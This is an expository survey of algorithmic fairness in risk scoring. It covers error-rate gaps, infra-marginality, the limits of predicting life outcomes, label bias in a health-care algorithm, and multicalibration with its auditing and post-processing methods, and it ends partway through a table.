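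Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40 per cent. Chen and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. More data would therefore do little to narrow the gap in false positive rates, which was already about 8 points.

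Noise probably explains much of what remains, but it is hard to measure. One method gave a lowest possible error rate of 10 to 19 per cent for men and 4 to 7 per cent for women. Another gave a figure of no more than 4 per cent for men, which contradicts the first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, without assumptions about the data, estimates of noise may not approach the true value even with more data.

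Chen and colleagues also looked for the groups in which the gap was largest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2 per cent of the high-earning women and 15.7 per cent of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3 per cent of the women and 46.1 per cent of the men. Recording managerial jobs in finer categories might therefore narrow the gap. In a different task, predicting book ratings from the text of reviews, the squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. They estimated that more reviews from the less represented sex might remove this gap completely.

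Extra information can widen the gap between groups if it helps only one of them. Suppose the office can use a new question to identify exactly which of group A's 50 low scorers will have the outcome. A's false negative rate falls from 20 per cent to zero, while B's stays at 50 per cent. Nobody in B is worse off, but the gap has grown from 30 to 50 points.

### The best trade-off the data allow

A developer who has tried to equalize error rates may want to know whether a better method would have lost less accuracy. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) separate discrimination inherent in the data distribution (aleatoric) from discrimination that the developer's choices add (epistemic). For each permitted gap in error rates, they look for the highest accuracy any rule could reach if the developer knew the distribution perfectly. These values form a curve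 called the fairness Pareto frontier.

Groups A and B give two points on such a curve. An office that knows every true risk is right 80 per cent of the time if error rates may differ between the groups, and about 73 per cent of the time if they must be equal. This loss of 7 points comes from the data alone. If a developer's rule had equal error rates but was right only 65 per cent of the time, the further loss of 8 points would be epistemic.

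Wang and colleagues searched for the frontier among tables that give the share of people flagged for each combination of group and outcome, rather than among every conceivable rule. Each table is enough to calculate accuracy and the gap in error rates. But most of the tables are impossible to achieve with the available records. When the researchers ignored this restriction, they calculated an accuracy of nearly 100 per cent, because a table with no errors satisfies every fairness condition.

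To exclude impossible tables, they used a theory that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Blackwell compared sources of evidence about something unknown. He proved that one source is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when someone could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first. Here the unknown is a person's group and outcome, and the first source is their record. The second is the decision, which is produced from the record, perhaps with a coin toss. A table is therefore achievable only if its decisions are never more useful than the record, whatever the payoffs for being right or wrong.

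Each set of payoffs gives an inequality that the table must satisfy. For example, if every correct decision is worth 1, no rule for groups A and B can earn more than 0.8 per person, which excludes the table with no errors. Since there are infinitely many inequalities, the algorithm starts with a few and finds the best table that satisfies them. It then adds the inequality that this table violates most, and repeats. If it stops early, some impossible tables remain, so the answer is an upper bound on accuracy. An existing method gives a lower bound, because it already achieves that accuracy.

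On the census and COMPAS data, the best existing methods came very close to the upper bound. Wang and colleagues cite a survey that counted nearly 400 fairness algorithms by 2022, and they conclude that new ones bring diminishing returns on such data. They removed sampling error by training and testing the methods on the same complete datasets. Their result therefore applies to a developer with effectively unlimited data, and an office with a few thousand files could do much worse.

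Wang and colleagues then deleted 10 per cent of the entries for white defendants in the COMPAS data, and 10, 50 or 70 per cent of those for African-American defendants. They did the same for men and women in the census data, and filled each gap with the most common value. As they deleted more data from one group, both the frontier and the accuracy of existing methods fell, because equal error rates limit every group to the accuracy possible for the group that is hardest to predict.

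In this classification, the loss from missing data is aleatoric, or "inherent in the data", even if the office caused it by keeping worse files on one group and the people in that group are not inherently harder to predict.

### Why one threshold gives different error rates

When every score equals the true risk, a group's error rates are:

False positive rate = (sum of 1 − p(x) over flagged people) / (sum of 1 − p(x) over everyone)

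False negative rate = (sum of p(x) over unflagged people) / (sum of p(x) over everyone)

The sums include people far from the threshold, which causes infra-marginality. Moving ten people in group B from 0.2 to 0.1 would change B's false negative rate, although the office would treat them as before. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore warn that a group's higher false positive rate can result from either a lower threshold or a higher base rate.

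Under Chen and colleagues' formula, this effect is noise. The scores for groups A and B are perfect, so the entire gap between their false positive rates of 20 and 5.9 per cent counts as noise. Yet the two groups are equally hard to predict, with a Brier score of 0.16 in each, so an office would be wrong to read the gap as a sign of worse data on one group.

The same problem affects other common tests for discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes a case in which police search red drivers when the chance of finding contraband is above 30 per cent, and blue drivers when it is above 25 per cent. The following numbers, for 100 drivers of each colour, produce the effect:

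| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 30% | 25% |
| Drivers searched | 40 at a risk of 35% | 20 at 60% and 10 at 27% |
| Drivers not searched | 60 at 10% | 70 at 5% |
| Share searched | 40% | 30% |
| Searches that find contraband | 35% | 49% |

The police are harder on blue drivers, because they search a blue driver with a risk of 27 per cent but would not search a red driver with the same risk. Both comparisons wrongly suggest the opposite, since the police search red drivers more often and find less when they do. The paper recommends estimating the risk thresholds for searching directly.

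### How predictable are people's lives?

The Fragile Families Challenge, held in 2017, tested how well researchers could predict what happens to families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the results from 160 teams. The teams used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, which included 12,942 pieces of information about each family from the child's birth to age nine.

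The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or took job training. The teams could train their models on the outcomes of 2,121 families, and the organizers tested the models on other families.

The organizers measured accuracy by R², the proportion by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. For a yes-or-no outcome with base rate p, this is

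R² = 1 − Brier score / (p(1 − p))

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of zero means predicting no better than the average does. The perfect scores in the earlier example have an R² of 0.36 in group A and 0.26 in group B. In the Challenge, the best R² for school grades was 0.19, and the other five outcomes were also hard to predict. The best models were only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert. If a calibrated score for a yes-or-no outcome had an R² of 0.19 in each of two groups, the average scores of people without the outcome would differ between the groups by 81 per cent of the difference in base rates.

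The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so different methods tended to fail on the same children. This suggests that the data lacked the necessary information, but does not prove it, because every method may have missed the same patterns in such a small sample.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to look for explanations. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. Some events happened too late to be in the model's data. One girl's father died after the age-nine survey. A boy was predicted to average 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games.

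In other cases the survey had missed something. A girl who did better than predicted had help from an elderly neighbour, who got her ready for school each morning. Another girl chose "not very close", the lowest option, to describe her relationship with her mother. That answer did not capture the physical fights or the times her mother threw her out.

These accounts are plausible, but they explain the grades with hindsight, and other children who lost a parent may have done well at school. The accounts also cannot show how much of the total error each cause produced. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Adding many questions would make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 existing questions had only two answers, the possible combinations of answers would far outnumber the people who have ever lived.

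The low accuracy extended beyond the six outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the model they selected did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But the median gain over a single-variable regression was only 0.01. They used half of the study's families, so small samples may still account for some of the error.

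A competition in the Netherlands largely removed the problem of sample size. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) had 147 researchers predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One version of the task used government registers, with training data on about 4 million people. The other used a detailed survey, and its training data included known outcomes for only 987 people.

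| Best model | Share of people who had a child that it identified | Share of people it flagged who had a child |
|---|---|---|
| Government registers | 64% | 55% |
| Survey | 66% | 91% |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which made them easier to predict, but the survey model still had a lower squared error when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. Beyond about 100,000 training cases, more register data hardly helped. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have children, which reduced the error more than millions of extra register records did.

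Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error comes from chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the two percentages in the table and has a maximum of 1. In a simulated population where everyone's intentions were known and fixed, the best possible F1 for the survey task was between 0.86 and 0.94. The best survey model scored 0.76. The gap comes from missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of chance, in unknown proportions. Some of what the simulation treats as chance might also become predictable with better knowledge of biology.

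### What language models add

Language models might learn more from small datasets because they already contain general knowledge about people's lives. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *LifeSentence* for a 24-billion-parameter model that they trained further on life histories written as text. Direct comparisons have been less encouraging. In the Dutch competition, a language model trained on the registers had an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of the best model based on decision trees. The teams submitted those models in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the much stronger language models of late 2026.

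*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four language models with ordinary regression in predicting the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries, and found regression more accurate. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested six newer models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that their predictions varied much less than people's actual answers. Good predictions vary less than outcomes whenever some uncertainty remains, so this is not necessarily a fault. For example, true risks of 0.2 and 0.8 vary less than outcomes of 0 and 1.

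There is better evidence that language models can extract information from records that older methods could not easily use. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models' predictions from essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958 were about as accurate as those from genetic data or expert assessment, or more accurate. In that case, the essays held more information than a list of survey answers.

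Cantrell and colleagues leave open whether newer methods would do better on their 484 outcomes. A stronger model could find patterns that earlier ones missed and use essays or case notes. But with a fixed record, its error cannot fall below the irreducible error, and no record made when a child was nine would show that a healthy parent was going to die unexpectedly.

### A score calibrated to the wrong outcome

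The analysis so far has treated the recorded outcome as the truth. Chen and colleagues deliberately set aside historical bias in the outcomes. A model can have no bias or variance by their definitions and still predict the wrong thing.

Random recording errors are the milder problem. If clerks reverse a random 10 per cent of outcomes in each group, a true risk of 0.8 appears as 0.74 and a true risk of 0.2 as 0.26. The scores become less informative, but people with the same true risk still get the same score, whatever their group.

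Suppose that clerks record every outcome in group A but only half of those in group B. A member of B with a true risk of 0.8 has a 0.4 chance of a recorded outcome. A score of 0.4 is calibrated to the records but is only half the true risk. More data recorded the same way will not reveal the error, and neither will an audit that relies on the same records.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this kind of error in a widely used American health care tool. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. The tool predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

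The score was roughly calibrated as a prediction of cost in both groups. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the score badly understated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

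The researchers simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The estimate uses the number of chronic conditions to measure need, though no single number can fully describe a person's health.

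Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients needs to predict a different outcome. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) used the study's data to train one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of chronic conditions, both from the same information. The health model reduced the racial gap in prediction error by 0.47 conditions, a large change given that the average patient had 1.35. The cost model also overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, and the health model removed that gap.

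Health records can be a poor measure of health. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a diabetes score trained on doctors' diagnoses. People who seldom see a doctor may have diabetes without a diagnosis, so the score underestimated the risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

When the right outcome is unavailable, leaving out some predictors can improve both accuracy and equity. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trained simple and complex models on the costs in Obermeyer and colleagues' data, then checked how well they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. An extra predictor may help a model forecast cost by indicating who gets less care when ill, but a measure of need should not depend on that information.

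This qualifies advice that Obermeyer and co-authors later gave in a guide for organizations, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). They had found that choosing the wrong outcome to predict was by far the more common source of bias. They urged developers to focus on that choice because a model trained on a biased substitute for the intended outcome will be biased whatever its inputs. However, the inputs can still affect the size of the bias.

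## Calibration for many overlapping groups, from 2018

As the blanket scores for groups A and B showed, a score can be calibrated within groups and still miss large differences between their members. Checking more groups does not always reveal the problem. Suppose that an office scores 400 people, with 100 in each of four categories, and that everyone in a category has the same true risk:

| True risk | Men | Women |
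|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 40 and over | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The office gives everyone a score of 0.4. The outcome occurs for 40 per cent of each sex and 40 per cent of each age group, so the score is calibrated for all four groups. But it differs from every person's true risk by 20 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.5, the office flags nobody, although half of the people have a risk of 0.6.

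In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues addressed such cases in *Multicalibration* by requiring a score to be calibrated within every group in a collection of overlapping groups. The score in this example fails this requirement if the collection includes men under 40.

### Choosing the groups

A group can be any set of people that a yes-or-no rule picks out from the records, and the rule need not use race or sex. The collection of groups might contain every combination of up to four recorded attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can define.

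The collection cannot contain every possible group, because that would include groups of one, and a score perfectly calibrated for each of those would have to equal the true risk of every record. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, point out that any imperfect model fails for some group, such as the people it turned out to be wrong about. Nobody could have identified that group beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only for groups that someone could identify efficiently from the records.

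They measure the error at each score relative to the number of people in the group who have that score. If they measured it relative to the size of the whole population, a developer could evade the requirement by spreading a group over many slightly different scores, so that the error at each score looked negligible.

A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average score in each group be close to the group's actual rate of the outcome. Suppose everyone in a group has a true risk of 0.5, and a model gives half of them a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1. The average score is correct, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy for this group, even though it gives different scores to people with the same risk. Multicalibration rules this out, because half of the people who score 0 have the outcome, when almost none of them should.

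### Finding an error and correcting it

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with a score of 0.5 for everyone, or with the scores of an existing model.
2. Divide the scores into narrow bands, such as 0.35 to 0.45.
3. For each group and band, compare the average score with the share of people who have the outcome.
4. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift the scores of all those people by the gap, keeping them between 0 and 1.
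5. Repeat until no sufficiently large combination of group and band fails, then give everyone in a band the band's average score.

Suppose the office starts from its blanket score of 0.4, and the groups in its collection are men, women, people under 40, people 40 and over, and men under 40.

| Correction | Group that fails at a score of 0.4 | People whose scores change | New score | Brier score afterwards |
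|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.24 |
| 1 | Men under 40 | Men under 40 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| 2 | Men | Men of 40 and over | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | People under 40 | Women under 40 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 4 | Women | Women of 40 and over | 0.6 | 0.20 |

Men as a group pass the calibration check at first. After the first correction, the only men who still score 0.4 are 40 or over, and 20 per cent of them have the outcome, so the group fails. A correction for one group can upset calibration in another, so the algorithm has to keep checking. In this example, this effect also means that adding a single overlapping group leads the office to the true risk of all four categories.

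The Brier score falls at every step, for a simple reason. Suppose that, in the set of people who fail the check, the average outcome exceeds the average score by δ. (If the scores are too high, δ is negative.) Adding δ to the score s of someone with true risk p reduces the squared distance between them by

(s − p)² − (s + δ − p)² = 2δ(p − s) − δ²

The average of p − s over the set is δ, so the average reduction is 2δ² − δ² = δ². If the set makes up a share m of the population, the Brier score falls by mδ². In the example, m is 1/4 and δ is 0.2 or −0.2, so the Brier score falls by 0.01 each time. Cutting off scores at 0 and 1 can only bring them closer to the true risks.

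The process must therefore stop. A score of 0.5 for everyone has a Brier score of 0.25, and no Brier score is below zero. If the office corrects only sets that contain at least a share m of the population and have a gap above α, it can make at most 0.25/(mα²) corrections. The limit is 10,000 corrections for sets of at least 1 per cent of the population and gaps above 5 points. It does not depend on how many groups are in the collection. The final score is also fairly simple to store and calculate, since it consists of the starting score and a list of corrections.

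Equalizing error rates usually reduces accuracy, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if a version of their method substantially changes a model's scores, the new scores are closer to the true risks.

Finding the failing group can be slow. An office can check a list of groups one by one, but a collection defined by a general rule may contain billions of groups. The search is then a learning problem, equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the model's errors slightly better than chance. No known method solves this problem quickly in every case.

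### How much data it takes

The office sees outcomes, not true risks, so it needs data on enough people to measure each gap. It also chooses what to check next based on what it has already found, so it can easily mistake noise in the sample for a real error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this danger with methods from differential privacy, the mathematics of publishing statistics without revealing individuals' data. Their algorithm submits its current average prediction for a set of people and receives the measured value only if the two are far apart.

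The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only about doubles it. It grows much faster as the tolerance or the size of the smallest protected group shrinks. Small groups, which are the most likely to be neglected, are therefore the hardest to protect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may mean little if a lender has made few loans to a group or hasn't recorded the information that distinguishes the group's reliable borrowers.

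Later algorithms needed less data. The best need a number of cases that grows like 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted calibration error averaged over all scores, but until recently they achieved this rate only by drawing each person's score partly at random. Known methods without random scores needed about 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted error required 64 times as much data, compared with 8 times for the methods that used them.

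With random scores, two people with identical records can receive different scores. Drawing one score for each record and keeping it would prevent this, but *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that it can also make calibrated scores miscalibrated. Suppose half of the people have a record that never goes with the outcome, and the other half have a record that always does. A model gives people with the first record a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for people with the second. Exactly a third of the people who score 1/3 then have the outcome, as do two-thirds of those who score 2/3, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. If an office instead fixes one of the two scores for each record, the average calibration error is at least 1/6, whichever scores it picks.

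Fixing the draws in advance causes little harm when every record is rare, because the errors tend to cancel. When a record is very common, the office can estimate its true risk directly. The difficult records are those in between. Noarov and Roth solved the problem in June 2026 by calculating a range for each record's true risk, which is narrow for common records and wide for rare ones. The algorithm picks scores only near that range, so little randomness is left for the common records, and the office can fix the draws permanently. The resulting score treats identical records identically and needs only about 1/ε³ cases. These rates leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so an office cannot use them to work out how many files it must collect.

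### The probability of a single event

Multicalibration brings scores closer to the true risks, but a person's true risk is hard to interpret. If records contain only age and a few test results, it is easy to understand as the share of people with the same record who have the outcome. If a hospital also stores each patient's genome, every record is unique, so that share is based on one person's outcome.

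*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates what philosophers call the reference class problem with the example of Alice, who wants life insurance. An insurer can calculate what share of 65-year-old women with high blood pressure, like Alice, die within a year. But Alice also belongs to groups defined by her weight, job, marital status and vaccination history, and the death rate may differ between these groups. If the insurer counted only people who match everything known about her, the group would be too small to measure a death rate.

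Outcomes alone, however many we record, cannot show whether the remaining uncertainty is due to chance or to ignorance. Suppose that it rains on about half of all days. Each day might have a 1/2 probability of rain. Or, as Roth and colleagues imagine, God might have chosen half of the days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the others. The weather records would look the same either way.

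Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace the question of whether a score is true with the question of whether anyone could show that it is false. For each person, one simulates an outcome by tossing a coin that comes up "yes" with a probability equal to the score. The score is outcome indistinguishable if no test in a chosen collection can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones. For every test T, the following difference must be at most ε:

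| P(T accepts a person with their real outcome) − P(T accepts a person with their simulated outcome) |

Suppose a test accepts men under 40 who have the outcome. It accepts 60 of the office's 400 people (15 per cent) when given real outcomes, but only 40 on average (10 per cent) when given outcomes simulated from the blanket score of 0.4. The 5-point difference shows that the score is miscalibrated for these men. The difference disappears after the office raises their scores to 0.6.

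How demanding the requirement is depends on what the test can use. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival:

| What the board can use | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|
| Patients' records and outcomes | Roughly multiaccuracy |
| The program's score for each of those patients as well | Roughly multicalibration |
| Scores for any other patient the board asks about | Stronger than multicalibration |
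| The program's code | Stronger still |

Scores that satisfy the first two requirements need not be much more complex than the tests. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for some patterns of outcomes, no score that is quick to compute can satisfy the last two, even though every test is quick to run. Their proof relies on plausible assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. They conclude that auditors should be able to query a model on cases of their choice, because auditors who see only past predictions are limited to weaker tests. The proof uses specially constructed patterns, so it doesn't show how often querying would expose a fault in a real tool.

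A score can pass the tests and still be wrong. If outcomes followed a fixed rule too complex for anyone to compute, a score of 0.5 for everyone could pass every efficient test. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can therefore learn a wrong model without anyone being able to tell.

### Reconciling two models

Two models can both be multicalibrated for a large collection of groups and still give Alice very different scores. An insurer would then find it hard to justify charging her more based on one model when an equally good one rates her as low risk. Roth and colleagues show that such disagreements cannot be common if both sides accept the same data and are willing to correct their models.

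Suppose two models give different scores to 200 people. For 100 of them, model 1 gives a score of 0.7 and model 2 gives 0.3. For the other 100, the scores are the other way round. Half of the people in each set have the outcome. The models have the same Brier score, so overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. But in each set, both models' scores are 0.2 away from the measured rate of 0.5. Changing all the scores to 0.5 makes the models agree and lowers the average squared error for these people from 0.29 to 0.25.

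The general procedure relies on the same idea. Suppose the models differ by more than ε for a share q of the population. One separates the people to whom model 1 gives the higher score from those to whom model 2 does, and takes the larger set, which contains at least q/2 of the population. The models' average scores in this set differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be more than ε/2 away from the measured outcome rate. Shifting that model's scores by its error reduces its Brier score by at least

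(q/2) × (ε/2)² = qε²/8

The two sides repeat this until the share of people for whom the models differ by more than ε is below q. As with multicalibration, the process must end because the Brier scores cannot fall below zero. The amount of data needed does not depend on the length of the records or the complexity of the models. It is not much more than the two sides would need to agree on the average outcome in a single group containing a share q of the population.

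Researchers often find many equally accurate models that disagree, because they consider only models of one type, such as short decision trees. A corrected tree may no longer be a short tree. An office that insists on a simple model for transparency may therefore have to accept some disagreement between equally accurate models.

Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees that the models' predictions agree, but not that they are correct. Two forecasters may both predict a 50 per cent chance of rain every day until a third predicts more accurately. If the recorded outcome is the wrong one to predict, as costs were for the health care tool, the models will produce matching predictions of the wrong outcome.

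The guarantee may also do little to reassure an individual. Suppose the models agree about 99 per cent of people, but not about Kasey. Roth and colleagues reply that such cases are few enough for an office to send them to a panel of experts or use whichever score is better for the person. This works less well if the cases are concentrated in one small group. The guarantee allows that, because it limits only their overall share.

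### Results on real data

Roth and colleagues cite two medical papers by Barda and colleagues, from 2020 and 2021, as applications where multicalibration improved individual predictions. Hansen and colleagues observe that earlier practical work used small models or only one or two datasets.

In their own study, they ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, credit default and medical care, along with two text datasets and two image datasets. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or older people, and measured the largest calibration error in any group. They gave every method the same total amount of data, so any cases set aside for multicalibration could not be used to train the original model.

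On the tabular datasets, multicalibration did not improve on simple neural networks trained in the ordinary way. This fits the mathematics of the algorithm, since correcting a large error in a sizeable group reduces squared error. A flexible model that already minimizes squared error well should therefore leave few such errors. Hansen and colleagues found that the method could help models poorly calibrated to begin with, and large models for images and text, but it overfitted easily unless they tried many settings. Platt scaling, an older method that passes all scores through a single S-shaped curve regardless of group, sometimes did nearly as well with far less computation.

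These results suggest that an office with a few thousand files in table form should first check calibration in many groups, and apply a multicalibration algorithm only if it finds a problem. The study tested only groups the researchers chose, so it could have missed large errors in others.

The technology company Meta has used multicalibration on a much larger scale. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that needs only a list of features, such as age and country, not a list of groups. It trains a set of decision trees to predict the outcome from those features and the model's current score. The trees find combinations of features and scores where the model is wrong, and correct the scores there. The algorithm repeats this with the new scores until another round would increase the error on data held back for testing. If the first round would increase this error,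 the algorithm leaves the model unchanged.

Meta uses the algorithm on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. In live comparisons, it beat Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models. On another of the company's systems, which has more than 120 models, it reduced prediction error, on a standard measure, for 88.7 per cent of them and improved overall calibration for 86 per cent. Tax and colleagues report a more consistent benefit than Hansen and colleagues. One likely reason is the amount of data, since Hansen and colleagues found that the algorithms worked best with large datasets. However, these overall figures do not measure how much the worst-served groups gained.

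### Checking a score from outside

An auditor might want to know a score's distance to multicalibration, which is how much the score would have to change, on average, to become perfectly multicalibrated. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot, in general, determine this distance from any finite amount of data.

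The difficulty arises even with three equally common records, a, b and c, whose true risks are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. One group contains a and b, and the other contains b and c. A score of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated in both groups, so its distance from the nearest perfectly multicalibrated score is zero. If the true risk of a is instead 0.8001, no single score for everyone is exactly right in both groups. The only perfectly multicalibrated score is then each record's true risk, and the distance jumps to 0.3. No sample can establish that a risk is exactly 0.8 rather than slightly higher.

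An auditor who allows a tolerance can still compare average scores with outcome rates in each group, and would find a gap of only 0.00005 here. Derhake and colleagues also propose measures of distance that avoid the jump. One of them also requires calibration in the overlaps between groups. Record b would then have to be calibrated by itself, so a score of 0.5 for b would count as far off whether the risk of a was 0.8 or 0.8001.

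A more common obstacle is that the office has not recorded who belongs to which group. Privacy law may restrict access to the information, or nobody may have thought it necessary to collect. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, show what an auditor can learn by guessing membership from other features. If the guess is wrong for a share e of people and the model's Brier score is L, then

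true calibration error ≤ calibration error in the guessed group + the smaller of e and √(L × e)

They also show that multicalibrating a model for the guessed groups can lower this upper limit. If the guess is wrong for 4 per cent of people, L is 0.16 and the error in the guessed group is 0.01, the true error is at most 0.05. But this measure averages over the whole population, counting people outside the group as zero. For a group that makes up half of the population, an error of 0.05 means an average gap of up to 10 percentage points between scores and outcomes. For a group that makes up 10 per cent, the average gap could be as large as 50 points, so the limit guarantees very little.

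### Adding error-rate limits later

Multicalibration does not equalize error rates. The original scores for groups A and B equal the true risks, so they are multicalibrated for every possible collection of groups, but the two groups still have different error rates. The theorem about calibrated scores also applies to multicalibrated scores, because multicalibration is a stronger form of calibration.

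Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider this acceptable in some cases. Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that lowered its risk estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalize false positives would misinform them. Multicalibration instead requires the company to look for what distinguishes people at high and low risk within each population. Bharti and colleagues give a similar example from breast cancer screening, where equalizing false positive rates across age groups might cause doctors to miss more cancers in older women.

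An office that does want equal error rates can still start with a multicalibrated score. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues sets a separate rule for each group. In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) extend it to groups that overlap. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations of membership, too many to manage with a separate threshold for each, but Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the best rule needs only one number per group.

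For false positive rates, each number raises or lowers the penalty for wrongly flagging a member of that group. The office adds up the numbers for all the groups a person belongs to, less a constant that is the same for everyone. If the total is Λ, a false positive counts as 1 + Λ times as bad as a miss, and the office flags the person when

score > (1 + Λ)/(2 + Λ)

When the total is zero, the threshold is 0.5. If the total for women under 40 is 0.5, their threshold is 0.6. The office may still have to draw lots among people exactly at a threshold, as it did with groups A and B.

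Calculating the numbers requires people's records but no further data on their outcomes. If the score is multicalibrated for the groups, for the decisions of a chosen class of models and for combinations of the two, the resulting rule is about as accurate as the best model in that class that meets the same limits. An office that later relaxes a limit from 5 to 10 points, or drops it, can reuse the same score instead of training a new model. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore recommend training for multicalibration even when the final aim is equal error rates. In preliminary tests on census data from Pennsylvania, their method quickly came close to meeting the limits they set.

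The limits are looser for small groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues multiply each group's deviation from the overall false positive rate by the share of the population that is in the group and does not have the outcome. If that share is 2 per cent and the product can be at most 0.01, the group's false positive rate can differ from the overall rate by up to 50 percentage points. An office has to choose the tolerance with its smallest group in mind, and it needs enough data on that group to enforce the tolerance.

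## How large the conflict is and when it can be avoided, from 2020

The theorems of 2016 and 2017 rule out certain combinations of exact conditions, but an office may not need conditions that strict. It may require one condition of the score and another of the decision, accept small differences between groups, or predict something more finely graded than yes or no. Since 2020, researchers have worked out what each of these relaxations makes possible and how much unfairness must remain without them.

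### A calibrated score that produces equal error rates

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar consider a score that is given to someone else, such as a lender, who then chooses a threshold. If the score is calibrated in every group, the lender can use one threshold for everyone. If a false alarm is k times as bad as a miss, the best threshold is t = k/(k + 1). They ask when a calibrated score exists that gives equal error rates across groups at that threshold.

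Decisions can come from applying a threshold t to a calibrated score only if, in each group, the outcome rate is at least t among flagged people and below t among unflagged people. Flagged people all have scores of at least t, so their average score is also at least t, and for a calibrated score that average equals their outcome rate. The same reasoning applies to unflagged people, whose scores are all below t. If the condition holds, the office can build such a score by giving each flagged person the outcome rate among their group's flagged members, and doing the same for unflagged people.

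When error rates are equal, the condition becomes a pair of inequalities:

(1 − FNR)/FPR ≥ [t/(1 − t)] / (odds of the outcome in the group with the lower base rate)

(1 − FPR)/FNR > [(1 − t)/t] × (odds of the outcome in the group with the higher base rate)

For groups A and B with t = 0.5, the left sides must reach 2.125 and exceed 1. The randomized rule that equalized their error rates had a false positive rate of 13.5 per cent and a false negative rate of 46 per cent, which gives 4 and 1.9. A suitable calibrated score therefore exists:

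| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 34 | 26 |
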